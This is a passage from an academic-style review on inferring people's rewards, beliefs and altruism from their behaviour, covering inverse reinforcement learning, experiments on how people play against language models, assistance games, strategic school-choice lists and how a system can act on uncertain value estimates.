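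Rawat and Rust describe two ways to reduce the ambiguity. An analyst who knows γ, the person's expectations and the reward for one action in every state can work out the other rewards. For example, one study of people reading serialised fiction assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model will still fit perfectly but may predict the wrong behaviour after a change. The analyst can also observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, which fixes the rewards up to a constant.

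### Different aims or bad planning

Reward shaping assumes that the analyst knows how people turn their rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns rewards into actions, including any biases and mistakes.

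Suppose someone always joins in the joining game. They may value success and plan well. They may want to avoid success but plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what would serve them. Or they may want nothing and join out of habit. All three pairs of reward and planner predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observations can't distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs to the description of a sensible planner and reward gives the reversed pair. The pair with no reward needs only a description of the behaviour itself. These absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as the simplest explanation that fits.

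The theorem by Haile and colleagues about QRE was similar, but it concerned only the errors added to expected payoffs. Here the whole process of choosing is unknown, including a person's beliefs about others and the number of steps they reason. People's values may still be knowable, but an analyst has to assume something about how people plan, such as the level-k model, and behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

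### Starting from something known

One response is to use tasks where people's rewards are known to learn how they plan, and then use what was learned to infer their rewards in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this with simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning, including biases such as short-sightedness, and used it to infer unknown rewards. They also tried a version with no known rewards, which started by assuming that the agents plan nearly optimally.

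Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that analysts should combine learning with what they already know about human biases. Even a perfect learned planner would help only if people plan the same way in both sets of tasks, and the evidence that reasoning depth carries over between games is weak.

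Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers care only about winning the game, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Fixing the reward in advance allowed the researchers to infer what players believed about their chances from where they served. They concluded that players served suboptimally because these beliefs were distorted.

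A known bias can even make rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person could reach either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an analyst can't tell from this choice which reward they prefer. An optimist heads for the larger reward. The analyst therefore learns more from the optimist, but only if the analyst knows the person is optimistic.

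Researchers have made limited use of these ideas so far. In their 2026 review, Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether people choose badly because they can't find the best action or because they have mistaken beliefs.

### Companies that misjudge their rivals

Economists have made more progress with mistaken beliefs in dynamic games, where players' past actions affect their current options. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) used real data on where retail chains open stores. Like the experiments that changed only the partner's payoffs, their method needed an exclusion restriction, meaning a variable that affects a competitor's payoffs but not the player's own.

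A chain that already has stores in or near a market can expand there more cheaply, so its existing network affects its decisions. Aguirregabiria and Magesan assumed that a rival's network from the previous year does not directly affect a company's profit once the rival's current stores are taken into account. That earlier network can still change what the company expects the rival to do next.

They also had to assume that companies' beliefs about some markets were correct. They chose the markets close to the rival's existing stores, where a company has had more chance to see how the rival behaves, and allowed any beliefs about markets farther away. They then found significant evidence that companies' beliefs were biased. Assuming correct beliefs about every market made competition seem much less important to profits than it was. Xie found an error in the same direction for KFC and McDonald's.

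The method recovers beliefs and some useful functions of payoffs, though not every payoff. Its weak point is the assumption that companies judge their rivals correctly in nearby markets. If a company misjudged its rival there, the error would distort the estimates for all other markets.

### Separating altruism from a person's own rewards

When people work together, an analyst may also want to know whose rewards they are pursuing. A cook who keeps passing ingredients to a colleague may enjoy the task or may want the colleague to do well. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the total reward of person i in a group of n people as:

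$$R_i=r_i+\frac{c_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r_k$$

Here r_i is the person's own reward and c_i measures their altruism. A selfish person has c_i = 0, and someone who wants others to do badly has a negative c_i.

Their solution is to observe people in different groups. If the cook behaves the same way with a colleague who wants something else, the cook probably likes the task. If the cook instead helps with whatever the new colleague wants, the cook is more likely to be altruistic. A new colleague also changes the consequences of the cook's actions, so changing the group serves the same purpose as the second environment in IRL for one person.

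Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing each person in two groups can identify everyone's altruism exactly and their own rewards up to a constant. The consequences of actions must differ enough between the groups, and everyone must be in a QRE. They also assume that people know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The joining game can have three QREs, so their claim that each reward function has only one isn't true in general. The identification argument should still hold because it uses the policies people actually follow, but a method that has to solve for the equilibrium could find the wrong one.

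The method that worked best first estimates each person's policy, then looks for rewards and levels of altruism under which every policy is close to a logit response to the others. This avoids solving for an equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested it in a simulated kitchen with three chefs who worked two at a time. The chefs got rewards for cooking, delivering or both, and were all either selfish or slightly hostile to each other. In the table, random guessing would give an error of 1.

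| Data, with the same total number of interactions | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of chefs | 0.076 | 0.225 |
| All three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 |

In randomly generated games with three players, observing several groups reduced the error in estimated altruism from 0.352 to 0.024. An adapted version of Yu and colleagues' method, which used only one group, had an error of 3.3, much worse than guessing.

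The errors in these estimates matter if a machine is meant to use them to help someone. Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner and set how altruistic it should be. When the AI used estimates from all three pairs, the remaining chef did better as the AI's altruism rose, almost exactly as when it used the true rewards. When it used estimates from a rival method with data from only one pair, more altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

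All of these chefs were simulated, and each responded to what the others actually did. Blanco and colleagues found that people who cooperate also tend to expect more cooperation from others. A human chef, however, might withhold ingredients because they wrongly expect a colleague to waste them, and the method could mistake this for hostility. Changing the group wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the chef might be just as pessimistic about the next colleague.

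## Collecting and using value estimates when people respond to the system

The AI in Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated kitchen learned from chefs working together, then took one chef's place. This approach is safe only if people treat a machine as they would a colleague. A real chef might expect less of it, care less whether it succeeds, or act in ways meant to teach it something. The chef's behaviour would then change even though they liked the work as much as before.

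### Playing against machines

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment in which 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three, with a fraction of two-thirds. The students played first against each other and later against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Against the models, their average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share who guessed zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3% (11 students). Six of those 11 said the models would be able to reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

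Both models actually guessed 50. Any lower guess, including zero, would have won, so the students' mistake did them no harm. Some of the fall may also have come from practice, because everyone faced the humans first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that began with this game, the difference in average guesses shrank to about 4 and was no longer significant. The experiment took place in April 2024, and people may expect more of today's models.

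People's reasoning can also change with their partner. Bayer and Renou (2024), in *Interacting with Man or Machine*, found that people did much better on simple interactive reasoning tasks when their partner was human, but better on difficult ones when it was an AI. In further experiments with human experts as partners, they traced the difference to people knowing that the AI reasons correctly, rather than to the AI being non-human. A reasoning level estimated from play between ordinary people may therefore be wrong when the partner is known to be good at the task.

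Telling people when a machine is choosing can change the data. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), participants made each decision twice, once in case another person was choosing and once in case ChatGPT was choosing for that person. The other person received the money either way. In a stag hunt, which resembles the joining game, 76% cooperated with a human and 70% with ChatGPT. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the figures were 56% and 49%. A slight change in expectations could explain the drop in the stag hunt. In the joining game with x = 10 and λ = 0.5, a fall in B of only 6 percentage points would produce a drop of that size. When participants didn't know who was choosing, they behaved much as they did with humans, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT often.

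People can also come to expect better of a machine. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them playing against GPT-5.2. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate with it, and in 84% when they could chat once before each repeated game. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. The monetary payoffs were the same throughout. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating, with or without chat, so the increase in first-round cooperation came from the humans.

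Greater confidence in the partner could explain why people cooperated more after chatting. This is a simpler explanation than the one an analyst who held beliefs fixed would have to accept, which is that a few minutes of chat made people value mutual cooperation far more. People may also have cooperated because they disliked breaking their word, since participants kept almost all their promises to cooperate. The sessions without chat took place at a different university, but this is unlikely to account for a gap of 35 points.

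With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another human. Their estimated strategies also differed. Against humans, 40% copied the partner's last move and 15% always cooperated, while against the AI, 40% always cooperated and nobody seemed to copy. Anwar and Georgalos warn that these two strategies are hard to tell apart when cooperation rarely breaks down.

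The value of success, x, is more likely than B to carry over from human partners to machines. If a joint venture pays a player the same cash with either partner, the player has no obvious reason to value the cash differently. B, by contrast, is a belief about a particular partner. But x can also include concern for what the partner earns, and that concern may not carry over.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people bargain over 100 points with either a human or GPT-5.4. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to humans and 38.2 to the AI. When the AI opened, it almost always offered 40. People accepted 86.0% of its offers below 50 when its earnings went to nobody, and 97.6% when its earnings could count towards another participant's pay. The offers were nearly the same in both cases, but in the second, refusing one could reduce another participant's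 pay. An analyst can therefore try reusing an estimate of how much someone values their own money when the partner changes, but should measure the person's beliefs and concern for others again.

### When people teach the machine

People who know that a machine is learning from them may choose their actions to influence what it learns. Researchers model this as an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a payoff but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to choose actions that help the robot learn the payoff, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

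*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes literal people, who do what they like, from teachers, who act to show what they know. In its example, a robot watches someone walk and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If it isn't allowed, both take the pavement.

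Suppose a robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third, but if it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes that grass is definitely forbidden.

These beliefs matter if the robot has to choose its own route. Say that crossing the grass is worth 3 if it is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and that staying on the pavement is worth 0. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot still crosses, because its expected payoff is ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1 = ⅓, which is above 0. The other robot, which assumes the person is teaching, stays off the grass. Both robots cross after seeing someone on the grass. The table shows the average payoff for each pairing.

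| | Person is literal | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes the person is literal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot assumes the person teaches | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the payoffs of these pairings always have the same order, apart from ties. Let U be the payoff, with a first letter for what the person does and a second for what the robot assumes (T for teaching, L for literal behaviour). Then:

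$$U_{TT}\ \ge\ U_{TL}\ \ge\ U_{LL}\ \ge\ U_{LT}$$

The first and last steps hold because, for either kind of person, no robot does better than the one built for that kind. The middle step assumes that teaching a literal robot never does worse than ignoring it. Wrongly assuming that the person is teaching therefore leads to a payoff no higher than wrongly assuming that the person is acting literally.

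This makes the literal assumption safer in the worst case, but not always the better choice, because the two mistakes involve different people. In the example, treating a teacher as literal loses 0.50 compared with the right assumption, while treating a literal person as a teacher loses 0.25. If more than a third of people teach, the robot that assumes teaching does better on average.

The case for the literal assumption depends more on how real people teach. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid whose coloured tiles were either safe or took away points. Some participants earned only their own points, while others also earned the points of a learner who would see their route. The robot that assumed people were teaching did worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second, as the theorem predicts. But even with people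 who were trying to teach, it did no better than the literal robot.

One reason is that 30% of the would-be teachers fitted the literal model better. This explains only part of the result, since in simulations with that mixture the robot that assumed teaching still performed better. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's routes much better, but using it did not improve the robot's inferences.

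### Strategic school lists

Many cities ask families to rank schools and use the lists to assign places. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, describe the method Boston used, known as immediate acceptance or the Boston mechanism. Each school first considers only the students who listed it first and permanently admits them in order of priority until it is full. Rejected students then apply to the next school on their list, which can admit them only if it still has room.

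In their example, school A has two seats, and schools B and C have one each. Students 1 and 2 like A best. Students 3 and 4 like B best and A second. School B gives student 3 priority over student 4, while school A gives student 4 priority over everyone. If all four rank the schools honestly, A admits students 1 and 2, and B admits student 3. A is then full, so student 4 ends up at C. She could have got into A by listing it first.

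Her decision becomes the joining game if A is worth 6 to her, B is worth x and C is worth 0. Listing A first guarantees her 6. Listing B first gets her x if student 3 lists another school first, and 0 otherwise. If x = 10 and she thinks student 3 is equally likely to list B first or not, listing B first has an expected payoff of 5, so she lists A first. An analyst who took her list at face value would wrongly conclude that she prefers A to B.

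Che and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Chen and Sönmez in which about 80% of participants misreported their preferences under this mechanism. They also quote a Boston parents' group that suggested putting an undersubscribed school first.

Agarwal and Somaini (2018) treat each list as a lottery ticket. A list R gives a family a certain chance, L_R(j), of a place at each school j. If v_j is the value of that school to the family, the list they submitted must satisfy

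$$\sum_j L_R(j)\,v_j\ \ge\ \sum_j L_{R'}(j)\,v_j$$

for every other list R′ that they could have submitted. The analyst estimates the chances from the applications and priorities, then looks for values that make the submitted lists the best choices. According to *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences* (2023), the approach covers a broad class of mechanisms, including Boston's.

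Using the estimated chances in this way assumes that families know their chances. Suppose student 4 had an 80% chance at B but thought it was 50%. The analyst would infer from her list that 0.8x is below 6, so x is below 7.5, when it is really 10. This is the same mistake as assuming that a level-1 player's beliefs match observed play.

Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020) allow for families who don't play the game at all. As Chui and colleagues describe their model, non-strategic families report their true preferences, while strategic families respond noisily to everyone else, including the non-strategic ones. Leaving out the noise, if a share s of families in student 4's position are strategic, the share who list school B first is:

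$$(1-s)\Pr(x>6)+s\Pr(Bx>6)$$

In Bx, B is the believed chance of a place at school B. Suppose x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 and strategic families put that chance at 50%. Then 70% of non-strategic families list school B first, but only 40% of strategic ones do. If half of families are strategic, the overall share is 55%. An analyst who took every list as a true ranking would conclude that 55% of families prefer B, when 70% do.

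Comparing families with different priorities can help to separate the two kinds. Among families guaranteed a place at B, both kinds list it first whenever they prefer it, so their lists reveal the true 70%. The lower share listing B first among families without a guarantee then shows how many are strategic. This works only if priority affects families' chances but not how much they like the school. Priority often depends on living nearby or having a sibling there, and either could also make a school more attractive.

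### Rules that reward honest answers

Many school systems have adopted deferred acceptance, in which no place is final until the process ends. A school can drop a student it has provisionally accepted if someone with higher priority applies later. In the example, student 4 lists B first and is rejected, then applies to A and displaces student 2, so listing B first did not hurt her chances at A.

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. Honesty is a dominant strategy for students under deferred acceptance and for bidders in a second-price auction, so beliefs about others should not affect what people report. *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences* points out that this guarantee no longer holds if families can list only a few schools. If student 4 could list only one school, her best choice would depend on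 what she expected other students to do, as in the joining game.

But people don't always find a dominant strategy. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students also played two-player guessing games, where the target is always closer to the lower number, so zero can't lose. Only 16 of the 72 students chose zero in at least one of two such games, and only six chose it in both. A sizeable minority of Chen and Sönmez's participants misreported their preferences even under deferred acceptance. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) warns that treating submitted lists as fully optimal can seriously bias estimates of what students want.

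An analyst can rely less on students' honesty by using their assignments as well as their lists, and assuming only that each student prefers her assigned school to any other school that would have admitted her. This assumption still holds if she left out a school where she had no chance, but it reveals less about her preferences. In the example, student 2 is assigned to C, and neither A nor B would have admitted her, so her assignment shows nothing about which of the three she likes best.

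### Acting on a refusal

Suppose a system arranges joint ventures with the payoffs of the joining game, and a player keeps taking the safe 6. By privately varying the safe payment, the system learns that the player would join if the payment fell below 5, so Bx = 5. A system that ignores beliefs treats joining as having a certain outcome and sets x at 5. It then concludes that the player likes the venture less than the safe payment, and stops offering the venture.

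But x could be anything from 5 to 10 if the player gives the partner at least a 50% chance of joining. The next table compares two ways of getting the player to join. One changes expectations by having the partner commit first, which raises B to 1. The other changes payoffs by privately offering a bonus of 1.5 if the venture succeeds. Each number in brackets is the expected payoff of joining, and the player joins if it is above 6.

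| Value of success (x) | Belief (B) | Partner commits first | Bonus of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Joins (10) | Refuses (5.75) |
| 6.25 | 0.8 | Joins (6.25) | Joins (6.2) |
| 5 | 1 | Refuses (5) | Joins (6.5) |

The pessimist with x = 10 needs reassurance, and the bonus isn't enough because they expect to collect it only half the time. Reassurance won't change what the player with x = 5 does, because they never doubted the partner. That player will join for the bonus, but only because the system is paying them to do something they would otherwise rather not do. Their joining doesn't mean that the system has found out what they wanted.

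The system can act before it knows which pair is right. It can work out what each action would be worth to the player under every pair that fits, and look for one that does reasonably well under all of them. Suppose it can stop offering the venture, enrol the player automatically with a committed partner, or get the partner to commit and then let the player choose. The player loses 0.2 in time and trouble if the system gets a commitment and asks again. An action's regret is how much less it gives the player than the best action for the same x.

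| Action | x = 10 | x = 6.25 | x = 5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop offering | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Enrol automatically | 10 | 6.25 | 5 | 1 |
| Get a commitment, then ask | 9.8 | 6.05 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

Asking has by far the smallest possible regret, and it has the highest average payoff if the three pairs are equally likely. A system that maximized only the lowest possible payoff would stop offering, since that guarantees 6. It would then risk losing the player 4 to avoid a possible loss of 0.2.

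Asking is less attractive if people choose carelessly. With λ = 0.5, the player with x = 5 would still join 38% of the time, and automatic enrolment would do slightly better on average than asking (7.1 against 6.9). Asking would still have the smallest possible regret, at about 0.7.

Committing also produces evidence that the other two actions don't. A player who believes the commitment will join only if x is above 6, so their answer narrows the range of x. If the system stops offering, the player has no further chance to join, and the system's estimate that they dislike the venture can go uncorrected. But the player has to believe the commitment. Someone who gives it only a 90% chance of holding will refuse unless x is above 6.7, and that refusal could again look like dislike.

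Players who understand the system may also refuse in order to get better offers later. For example, a player with x = 10 and B = 0.8 would normally join for an expected payoff of 8. If the system rewards a refusal with a bonus of 1.5 in every later round, a player who refuses once loses 2 and then gains 1.2 per round, so they come out ahead after two later rounds. Offering commitments only to people who have refused also gives players a reason to refuse. The system can avoid this by making the same offer to everyone, or by basing each person's offer on what other people have done.
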